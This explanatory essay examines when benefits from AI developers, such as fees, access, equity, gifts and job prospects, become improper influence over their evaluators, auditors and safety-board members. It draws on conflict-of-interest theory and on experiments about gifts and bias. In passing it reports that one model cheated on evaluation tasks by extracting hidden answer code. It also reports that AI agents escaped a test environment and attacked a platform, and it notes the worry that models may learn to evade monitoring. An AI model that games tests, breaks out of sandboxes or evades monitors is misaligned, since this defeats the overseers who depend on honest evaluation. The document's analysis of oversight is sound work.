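# When benefits from an AI developer count as improper influence over its evaluators, auditors and safety-board members

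## Who judges AI developers, and what developers give them

AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, do most of their own safety testing and largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for release. Outsiders increasingly check that work by testing the models, auditing the company's safety controls, or sitting on boards with a duty to oversee its safety decisions. Nearly all of them receive something of value from the company they judge, even if it is only the access they need to do the job. Such a benefit becomes improper influence when it is likely to affect their judgment by means other than evidence and argument. Bribery law, auditing, the courts and medicine all have rules, some of them old, for deciding when that happens. AI has hardly any such rules, and developers are quickly taking on more outside evaluators, auditors and board members.

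### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who verify that the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea.

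On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. The accord's commitments include an independent external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that California's governor signed two laws in the same month. One is on standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check whether developers meet a standard, and the other creates a registry of evaluators.

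In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen organisations worldwide to meet this demand. They deal with a handful of very rich companies, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR "have all the bargaining power".

### The three roles

An evaluator tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices, and reports what it finds. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, is among the best known. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework (METR, 2026).

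METR used a good deal of discretion in reaching that verdict. It estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual method, but more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR declined to call any of its figures robust and based its verdict on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. METR says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but a benefit could influence a judgment this discretionary without anyone falsifying a result.

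Developers rely on outside assessments of their models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these assessments have shaped the company's decisions about releasing models, and it regularly publishes summaries of them. Policymakers and the public also rely on them because they seldom get another outside look at an unreleased model. However, METR warned readers not to treat its June evaluation as robust formal oversight.

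An auditor checks a developer against a stated standard or legal duty and gives a formal conclusion. The current example is the external auditor that each of the accord's six signatories has agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Under the accord, the auditor decides whether the company's safety controls work as intended. Each company writes its own minimum standards for its technical controls and has until 31 January 2027 to put them in place, so an auditor may start work a month before the standards exist. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

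The company's board, its customers and the officials who brokered the accord will all want to rely on the auditor's conclusion, and will often do so without seeing the evidence, much of which is confidential. In practice the roles of auditor and evaluator overlap, and the accord lets a company use either. The difference matters most to readers of the result, who tend to treat a formal conclusion that the controls work as final but are more likely to question the methods behind an evaluator's report.

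A safety-board member is a director, trustee or panel member who oversees a developer's safety decisions. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's text, under which each company gives this job to an independent committee of its board. The committee receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find. The six companies aim to have such a committee meet by 31 January 2027. Directors can in principle make the company repair a control or hold back a release, while evaluators and auditors can only report. Shareholders, staff and the public depend on directors to read what nobody else outside management will see.

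### What passes from developer to judge

Fees are the most familiar benefit. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. Anthropic is directly paying Accenture, the consulting firm it chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, but CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

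An assessor may earn more from a developer than the assessment fee. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

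Equity ties a judge's wealth to the developer's financial success, even if no money changes hands during the assessment. Judges can hold equity for innocent reasons. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that some of the people with the skills to assess models come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares for a certain period. Company directors commonly receive shares as pay.

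Medical conflict-of-interest rules commonly cover gifts, meals and paid travel, and an AI developer can fly an evaluator or a board member to a conference as easily as a drug company can fly a doctor. Evaluators embedded at a developer also receive more everyday hospitality. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday night, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become friends. Sharing an office with a developer's staff can have this effect even when the developer does not provide the space. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.

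Free tokens and computing matter because testing is expensive. Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and a long run of tests can use many tokens. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. However, it uses their products without paying for all the computing. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this arrangement and its work with nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

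Evaluators need privileged access more than any other benefit. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. Researchers also want such access for its own sake. Hashim suggests in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that it may tempt outside experts even more than money. Academics who evaluate models may also receive research grants for unrelated projects from a company whose models their laboratory tests.

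Several benefits are ones that assessors hope to receive later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". That hope can affect an assessor even if the developer offers or threatens nothing, and the effect is likely to be strongest on an assessor with one large client.

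Job offers work in much the same way. Hashim notes that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level economist's post at Anthropic pays nearly three times as much. Sometimes a developer offers to buy the whole organisation. In November OpenAI signed assessment agreements with four outside groups, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

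Donations are the most indirect tie. Most evaluators are nonprofits, and they are growing fast. METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. A donor who owns shares in a developer stands to lose money if an evaluator's unfavourable report delays a product. The developer itself has given nothing, and a policy of refusing money from developers and their employees would not exclude such a donation.

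### Benefits the work cannot do without

The simplest rule, forbidding judges to take anything of value from a developer, would end the assessments, because nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it. Answering the harder safety questions requires more than the model. METR worries that future models may learn to evade the developer's monitoring, and says that evaluators cannot check for this without deep access to internal systems. Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. Working this closely with a developer makes judges more likely to receive other benefits too, such as a desk in its office or Friday drinks with its staff.

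If "benefit" is read literally, giving an evaluator more time with a model would be a larger benefit, but it would also make for a better evaluation. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the model's release. According to AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that several evaluators have adopted, 20 business days or more are often necessary.

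Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people who know enough to judge AI developers will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A ban on every past tie would leave few competent judges.

Some benefits on the list are not indispensable in this way. Somebody other than the developer can pay the fee, though only the developer can supply an unreleased model. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pool money to pay such fees. A single benefit can also be partly necessary and partly not. Suppose a developer gives a nonprofit $300,000 in computing credit to test a model, the tests use $200,000, and the nonprofit may spend the rest on its own research. The first $200,000 paid for the test, and the remaining $100,000 is a gift.

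A definition of improper influence therefore has to specify which benefits it covers and what a critic must show before calling a covered benefit improper. It could include or exclude tokens that the tests consume, a round of drinks, or a shareholder's donation. It might be enough to show that the judge took the benefit, or the critic might have to show a bargain, an intention to influence, grounds for a reasonable outsider to have doubts, or a change in the verdict.

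People can agree on scope but disagree on proof, or agree on proof but disagree on scope. OpenAI's assurance that no payment depends on results concerns proof, because it rules out one kind of bargain, but it doesn't address the access an evaluator hopes to keep. In their open letter, evaluators object to a narrow class of ties, other significant commercial business, without requiring evidence that any finding changed. A definition with the widest scope and the lightest burden of proof would make it improper for METR to use the model it was testing. Almost everything developers now give their judges would be acceptable if the scope were narrow and the burden of proof heavy.

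## Improper influence, conflict of interest, bias and bribery told apart

People who object to a developer's payment to an evaluator may mean that the evaluator has a conflict of interest, that the developer is trying to influence the result improperly, that the report is biased, or that the payment is a bribe. Each complaint needs different evidence, so an evaluator who denies being bribed has answered only the last one.

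### What a conflict of interest is

The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, trace its modern sense to a 1949 court case and report that no ordinary English dictionary seems to have had an entry for it before 1971. Usage still varied between professions when they wrote. The American accountants' code of conduct did not contain the term and referred instead to threats to "independence" and "objectivity".

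Michael Davis, a philosopher who has written about conflicts of interest since 1982, defines the term in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*. On his definition, a person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to exercise judgment for someone else, and some connection, commitment or other interest makes them less likely to judge correctly than they otherwise would. A shareholder who praises a company's new model to friends has an interest but no conflict of interest, because they owe nobody an impartial judgment.

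Davis applied the definition to a case in which an engineering society invited the state board that licenses engineers to a joint meeting at a resort and offered to cover expenses. He valued this at no more than $500 a person over three days, less than most of the engineers could have earned in that time. He still thought the conflict was real, because board members might later see the society "with a friendlier eye than the facts justify". He added that a gift generally carries more emotional weight than the cash that paid for it. Instead of refusing, the board could disclose the arrangement and get the state's consent, though he thought it better for the state to pay as much of the bill as possible.

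On this account, a conflict of interest makes a judgment unreliable but doesn't determine which way it will err. In Davis's *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, an engineer sits on a committee choosing between grant proposals, one of them the engineer's own. The engineer may mark the rivals down, or try too hard to be fair and mark them too generously. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis writes. Similarly, an evaluator who owns a developer's shares might be too hard on its model in order to look honest, and people who rely on the report would be no better off.

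The political theorist Dennis Thompson supplied the vocabulary that medicine now uses for conflicts of interest. His 1993 definition, quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003), describes a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate finding about the model, and the secondary interests are the fee, the next contract and continued access. Wanting these is not wrong as long as they don't influence the finding.

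In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, built on Thompson's work but replaced "tends to" with a reference to risk. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary one. The institute stated that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone.

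This distinction is easy to lose when a definition is copied. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined medical organisations' manuals for writing treatment guidelines. Of 54 manuals that dealt with disclosure, only 19 defined a conflict of interest. The American Academy of Family Physicians used something close to Thompson's wording but left out "tends to be", so it defined a conflict as conditions in which a secondary interest does unduly influence judgment. Read literally, that definition would mean a doctor with a large shareholding in a drug company had no conflict as long as the guideline was sound.

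The institute's other addition, "or actions", answers an objection to Davis. Carson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions*, argues that a conflict can leave judgment intact. Someone may see what their duty requires and still be tempted by money not to do it. Carson expects Davis to call this a breach of loyalty instead, and replies that a conflict of interest caused the breach. The wider wording is more useful for AI. An evaluator might correctly conclude that a model is dangerous but hold the report back until after the release to stay welcome at the company, so the public would not be warned in time.

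Under Carson's own definition, an official whose duties clash with a relative's interests has no genuine conflict if the official is indifferent to the relative. To apply that to an evaluator whose sister works at a developer, someone would have to find out how the evaluator feels about her. The institute's definition avoids this problem because it classifies the situation and makes no claim about the person in it.

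### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Governments mostly approach the subject through the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich democracies. Its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service*, adopted in 2003, define a conflict of interest as a situation in which an official has private interests that "could improperly influence the performance of their official duties". The guidelines call this an actual conflict. A potential conflict is one that would arise if the official took on certain responsibilities in future. An apparent conflict exists where private interests seem able to influence the official improperly but cannot.

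An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has an actual conflict of interest if she is testing that developer's model now, and a potential one if her employer might assign her to test it next year. If she has sold the shares but an old web page still lists them, the conflict is only apparent.

The Institute of Medicine advised against treating apparent conflicts as a separate category, partly because contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts suggests that nobody has an actual conflict until they favour the secondary interest. This is a fair criticism of common usage, but it does not apply to the OECD's definition, under which an actual conflict requires only an interest that could influence the official. The institute also worried that a loose idea of appearances would let uninformed people or hostile reporters cast suspicion on proper conduct. This concern is stronger, and it may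 be why OECD training slides now tie the category to what a reasonable observer could perceive. The OECD (2026) concluded in March that the 2003 guidelines need no revision in the short to medium term, so the three categories are likely to stay in use.

Davis keeps the category because apparent and real conflicts need different remedies. More information resolves an apparent conflict, so the evaluator in the example can produce the record of sale. If she still held the shares, she would have to sell them, withdraw, or get informed consent from the people on whose behalf she judges. Consent is an awkward remedy for AI evaluations. The developer can easily give it, but the people who need protection when an evaluator holds the developer's shares are the policymakers and members of the public who rely on the report, and it is impractical to ask them all.

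### A state, an act and a result

A conflict of interest is a situation a person is in, while improper influence is something somebody does or offers. Bias and actual influence are both results. Bias is a judgment that leans away from what the evidence supports. Actual influence is narrower and means that a benefit changed the judgment.

A conflict of interest can exist without improper influence, bias or bribery. An evaluator inherits $40,000 of shares in a developer from an uncle, tests the developer's model the following week, and reports exactly what a colleague with no shares would have reported. The evaluator has a conflict throughout the test, even though the developer did nothing and the report is sound.

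Improper influence can occur alone. For example, a manager at the developer might email an evaluator to offer a consulting contract if the summary is "more balanced", but mistype the address so that the message never arrives. The evaluator doesn't know about the offer, so it gives them no interest that could distort the report, and the report is accurate. The manager has still tried to influence the report improperly. If the message had arrived, the evaluator might also have had a conflict of interest, because an open offer is itself something to gain. Carson quotes Davis as saying that bribe offers can create a conflict of interest.

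An evaluator can be biased without having a tie to the developer or being offered anything. An evaluator who has tested ten harmless models may expect the eleventh to be harmless and read an ambiguous transcript that way. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions do not make examiners immune to bias. They also list ideological commitments among the things that can predetermine a finding. A strong ideological commitment might count as a conflict of interest under Davis's definition, which includes any "commitment" that makes a person less reliable. An expectation about test results is a clearer example of bias without a conflict of interest.

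Improper influence, conflict of interest and bias often occur together. A developer that flies an evaluator to a resort may have acted improperly, and an evaluator who accepts has a conflict of interest. Whether the evaluator's next report is biased is a separate question, and usually the hardest to answer. A critic who alleges a conflict has to show the tie, which may be on a disclosure form, but one who alleges bias has to show that the finding departs from the evidence, much of which may be confidential.

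Bribery is one kind of improper influence, in which someone gives or offers a benefit in return for a particular act or judgment (the legal elements differ between statutes). An accepted bribe is more serious than a conflict of interest, and in the passage Carson quotes, Davis says that such a bribe generally creates "disloyalty at least; at worst, a crime". Similarly, the OECD prefers to speak of misconduct, abuse of office or corruption, rather than a conflict of interest, once a private interest has in fact compromised an official's duties. The Institute of Medicine says that actual distortion of a professional's judgment becomes a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct or kickbacks, and needs quite different procedures.

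A bribe can also leave the verdict unchanged. An evaluator who takes $50,000 to clear a model that would have passed anyway has still taken a bribe, even if the report is correct. Checking the report against the evidence would not reveal the payment.

### Where persuasion ends

Developers may influence evaluators only by giving them good reasons. An evaluator deciding whether a model could help someone make a pathogen should weigh the test results, the quality of the tests and arguments about how to interpret the results. Influence is improper when it affects someone's judgment other than through the reasons that person has a duty to weigh.

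The OECD likewise tells public officials to base their decisions on law, policy and the merits, without regard to their own gain. Daily Nous' *Philosophical Conflicts of Interest* notes that the benefits a philosopher would enjoy if a thesis were true are typically irrelevant to whether it is true. AI evaluators can check whether they could cite whatever changed their mind as a reason for the finding in their report. They could cite the company showing them that they had misread the log, but not the chance that the company may hire them again.

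#### Correcting a factual error

Suppose an evaluator's draft says that a developer had no monitoring on its coding agents, and the developer sends records of the monitoring. The evaluator should change the draft. The developer has influenced the evaluation, and may have turned an unfavourable finding into a favourable one, but only through evidence. An evaluator's assurance that it changed no conclusions at a developer's request is therefore not quite the right one to look for, because an evaluator should change a conclusion that the developer proves wrong.

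A developer has little reason to point out errors in its own favour. If a draft contains three mistakes that favour the developer and three that hurt it, and the developer corrects only those that hurt it, each correction is legitimate but the final report is still biased in its favour. Evaluators can reduce this bias by checking favourable findings as carefully as the ones the developer disputes. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving companies a defined opportunity to correct problems and raise reasoned disputes, with written justifications sent to the evaluator and an oversight body. A separate panel of evaluators would handle disputes over substance, and unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record, where an unexplained request to delete a paragraph would look weak.

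#### Arguing hard against a finding

A developer may send evaluators a forty-page rebuttal and put its best scientists on a call. Evaluators may find this unpleasant, but it is still argument, and a rule against it would deprive them of the people who know the model best. Pressure becomes improper when it would work just as well without the arguments. It works through exhaustion if the developer sends the forty pages the night before publication or calls every day until a tired evaluator gives in, and through fear if someone mentions during the call that the company is reviewing who gets access next year.

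A developer can also distort a judgment by withholding information. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid evaluation result, so that a company cannot improve its result this way. Withholding information involves no benefit, so a definition that covers only payments and gifts would miss it.

#### Paying an agreed flat fee

A fee that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the result gives the evaluator no direct reason to prefer one finding over another. If it is a normal price for the work, paying it is not improper influence, but it still leaves a conflict of interest. Carson quotes the ethicist Michael Bayles, who argued that every way of paying a professional sets the client's interest against the professional's. Hourly pay rewards unnecessary work, and a flat fee rewards doing as little as possible. An evaluator on a flat fee might therefore skip a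 last, expensive round of tests that could have found a problem.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that when companies can shop around for an evaluator, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient to win repeat business.

The Institute of Medicine would judge how serious such a conflict is by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could follow. It bases the likelihood on the value of the interest (generally measured against the recipient's normal income or budget), the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the professional has. It bases the potential harm on the importance of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the professional is. A $200,000 fee that means little to a large consulting firm could keep a small nonprofit running for a year. AI evaluators have a lot of discretion, as METR's choice of how to count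 GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed. The institute gave no formula for combining these factors and said that what counts as "undue" is a matter of judgment that depends on the context.

Even a flat fee can be improper if it is far above the market price, because the excess pays for nothing in the contract and works as a gift.

#### Hinting at more work

Suppose an evaluator is finishing a report when an employee of the developer mentions that the company is planning next year's testing budget and hopes this project ends well. The remark contains no information about the model. It can affect the finding only through the evaluator's hopes for more work, so it is improper influence even if the evaluator ignores it, and even though no one has proposed an exchange.

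A developer that announces its testing budget to every evaluator, at a time unconnected with any report, has not pressured anyone. It may still have given some of them a conflict of interest, because anyone with a report in progress now knows what they could gain. The conflict is clearer when an evaluator privately discusses a particular job with the developer. The OECD notes that people widely regard it as a conflict of interest when officials negotiate future employment before leaving office.

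#### Which reasons count depends on the role

Whether an argument is relevant can depend on the decision being made. Suppose a developer argues that an unfavourable finding would delay a release and hand the market to a less careful rival. An evaluator measuring whether the model exceeds a danger threshold should disregard this argument, because the rival's behaviour does not change what the model can do. A safety-board member deciding whether to release the model might properly consider it. Similarly, a warning that a report would publish instructions for making a pathogen gives an evaluator good reason to remove them, but not to soften the conclusion.

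The test therefore works only if someone has stated what the judge is supposed to decide. If a contract asks an evaluator for "feedback on safety", almost any consideration could count as relevant, and it will be hard to tell persuasion from improper influence.

### When a whole field depends on the companies it judges

A field can have a problem even when each transaction in it looks acceptable. In Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption*, individual corruption occurs when an official receives a benefit that does not serve the institution and provides a service in return, under conditions that reveal a quid pro quo motive. In institutional corruption, the benefit helps the institution do its proper work, but the institution systematically provides a service to the benefactor under conditions that tend to undermine the procedures that support its primary purposes.

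Unreleased models fit the description of the benefit well, since evaluators cannot work without them. Evaluators in turn provide a service, because a published outside assessment gives a release some credibility. The remaining question is whether the conditions tend to undermine the evaluators' procedures, for example by making it harder to publish a bad result.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig puts more emphasis on dependence. *Institutional Corruption Defined* (Lessig, 2013) describes a systemic and strategic influence that is legal, and perhaps even ethical by current standards, but makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose. Lessig compares this influence to a magnet beside a compass, whose needle still works but no longer points north. His main example is the US Congress, whose members depend on campaign donors. According to The University of Chicago Magazine,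 he calls this "dependence corruption" and distinguishes it from quid pro quo bribery. He has also applied his analysis of institutional corruption to finance, the media and universities.

AI evaluators clearly depend on developers. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. They also cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the companies' employees, who often share networks and views about which risks matter. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, which presumably has a stake in how the field is organised, but evaluators' own accounts also make it clear that developers control access.

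Dependence alone is not corruption under either definition. Lessig's definition requires an influence that actually diverts the institution from its purpose. Kalkar and colleagues give reasons to expect leniency, but no comparison showing that dependent evaluators reach softer findings than independent ones. Thompson's definition requires only conditions that tend to undermine procedures. Reports that developers restrict access, demand very short turnarounds and dispute what evaluators may publish are substantial but incomplete evidence of such conditions.

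Critics object that this stretches "corruption" too far. *The Political Nature of Corruption* reports that some scholars dismiss the systemic notion as confusing corruption with everyday politics. Every institution depends on somebody, as newspapers do on advertisers and universities do on donors. If dependence alone counts as corruption, most institutions are corrupt and the word no longer identifies a distinct problem. It is also a harsh word for people who have broken no rule and may have turned down better-paid jobs to do this work.

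Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, defends the concept of institutional corruption partly by what it implies for reform. Such corruption benefits an institution while undermining it, and can occur without anyone having a corrupt motive. Reformers should therefore look for another way to provide what the corrupting arrangement supplies, since prosecutors and ethics training would achieve little. *Defining Corruption in Context* includes institutional forms of corruption but limits what can count as an "abuse", so that the label does not depend wholly on who applies it.

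The reply shows that the problem is distinct and needs its own remedy, but gives less support for calling it "corruption". Accusing evaluators of corruption invites them to defend their honesty, which in most cases nobody has reason to doubt, and they can win that argument without changing the arrangement. "Dependence" seems a better term, with "institutional corruption" kept for cases where a critic can name the procedure that has weakened, such as an evaluator's freedom to publish.

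The remedies for an individual conflict of interest do not work for dependence on a developer for access, whatever that dependence is called. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer can sell them or hand the work to a colleague who owns none. If an evaluator who depends on the developer for access steps aside, the replacement will need access from the same company.

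## Why a test need not wait for proof that anyone was swayed

Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, an evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest even if her report on the developer's model is flawless. She might fairly ask why the shares should count against her when nobody can name a finding they changed.

The usual argument for not requiring proof of influence rests on four claims. First, outsiders can seldom tell whether a benefit influenced a judgment, and the person who received it may not know either. Second, benefits shift judgments on average. Third, a tie makes a report less useful to its readers even if it didn't affect the report. Fourth, keeping a conflicted judge off a case usually does less harm than discovering a bad judgment years later. Little of the evidence for these claims comes from AI, and the fourth claim can fail when competent judges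 are scarce.

### Influence is hard to detect

Suppose that evaluators who receive nothing from a developer reach favourable conclusions in 70% of their reports, and that a certain benefit raises the figure to 80%. Ten reports in every hundred would then be favourable only because of the benefit. To find this out, a researcher could compare reports by evaluators who had the benefit with reports by evaluators who did not. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (the "power" of the study) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of reports they would need in each group:

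n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. The middle term measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference the researcher hopes to detect.

No AI evaluator issues anything like 290 reports. One that produced ten a year in each group would need 29 years to reach 290 in each. Even established fields may not have enough. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers the core research on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. That came to 295 articles, barely enough to fill one of the two groups.

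A study with 20 reports in each group would have roughly an 11% chance of detecting a rise in favourable reports from 70% to 80%. It would probably find no significant difference, and the developer could cite that result as evidence that its benefits are harmless. A sample of realistic size would reveal only gross bias. About 32 reports in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 70% to 95%, but an evaluator that lenient would probably attract notice anyway.

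These figures also apply only if the two groups differ in nothing but the benefit. Developers choose whom to invite, and a developer with a safe model may be more generous with access, so a higher rate of favourable reports could reflect better models. Statistics can't show whether a benefit swayed a single report, because a critic would have to know what the same person would have concluded without it.

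The person making a judgement may be no better placed than an outsider to know whether a benefit swayed it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) offers a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested people's self-knowledge directly. They had 112 paid volunteers negotiate the sale of a company in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each of them. Each agent also wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if the estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors. On average, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6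 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, although they had all read the same documents and had the same reason to be accurate.

The agents admitted to some bias but badly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In another experiment with the same set-up, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of the estimates were that close. Unlike evaluators, these agents had openly advised one side before they tried to be neutral. Still, an evaluator's sincere assurance that she ignored a benefit is weak evidence that she did.

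### Benefits shift judgments on average

Moore and colleagues also tested 139 auditors from the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved the accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the role made no difference. The company's auditors also valued the disputed items more favourably, but not by a statistically significant amount.

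An eight-point gap in one experiment with hypothetical cases is modest evidence. But an imagined client is a much weaker tie than a real one, and these auditors had reason to guard against bias. Their consent form's title included the words "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after being convicted of obstructing justice.

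In the negotiation experiment, the researchers varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some hoped their principal would reward them with future business. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, and agents on the flat fee leaned towards their own side too. A flat fee therefore may not remove bias. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the other kinds of pay add no bias, because each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents. Small groups also weaken the test of personal closeness, in which a few minutes of friendly conversation between agent and principal had no detectable effect.

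Gifts raise a slightly different question, because the recipient already has the benefit and has nothing further to gain. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, isolated that case in an experiment. A decision maker received a fixed fee of 20 tokens to choose between two products on behalf of a client. The products were simple lotteries, so it was usually easy to see which was better. Before the choice, one of the two producers could give the decision maker two tokens, a tenth of the fee. Neither the client nor the producers learned which product the decision maker chose, and the computer matched everyone with new partners after each round, so the decision maker could not expect a later reward.

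Decision makers chose the giver's product 67.9% of the time, compared with 34.2% when no gifts were possible. Even when the giver's product was plainly worse, they chose it nearly half the time, compared with less than 10% without gifts. They also punished producers who could have given a gift but didn't. When such a producer had the better product, the share choosing it fell from 91.7% to 55.6%. In a field where gifts become customary, a developer that gives its evaluators nothing extra might therefore be judged more harshly than it deserves.

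The gift had no effect when the giver's product was plainly worse, and decision makers were more willing to repay the giver when buying for someone else than when buying for themselves. An AI evaluator is in a similar position to someone buying for others, because the public bears most of the harm from a mistaken clearance.

Malmendier and Schmidt used 356 students. *You owe me* (Romagnoli 2017), an article for the American Economic Association, reports that the version of the study published in 2017 used 740 and found the same pattern. Gifts three times as large had less effect, apparently because recipients had come to expect them. A benefit's low value is therefore little assurance that it won't influence the recipient. But the students were playing for a few euros and had no professional reputation to protect, so an evaluator who does have one might resist a gift more firmly.

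The experiment also qualifies the claim that people cannot see their own bias. Decision makers estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64.0% of the time, and the true figure was 63.9%. Most admitted that the gift had influenced them, although they believed it had influenced others more. These results may differ from those of the negotiation experiment because the right answer here was usually obvious, so people knew when they were departing from it. Evaluators often have no obvious right answer to compare their judgments with, and an evaluator who does know that a benefit swayed her has good reason not to say so.

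#### What happens when drug companies pay doctors

Medicine offers far more data than any experiment, because American drug companies must report what they pay doctors, and researchers can match these payments to prescriptions. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) matched them for 279,669 physicians and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing it over its alternatives, 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and 2.18 times as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant.

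A drug can still be prescribed rarely after the odds of prescribing it double. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, and multiplying the odds by 2.18 would raise that to about 1.3%. DeJong and colleagues also stress that they found a correlation and did not show cause and effect. Drug companies may buy lunch for doctors who already like their products. The dates don't show whether the meals came before the prescriptions, since the meals took place from August to December 2013 and the prescriptions covered all of that year.

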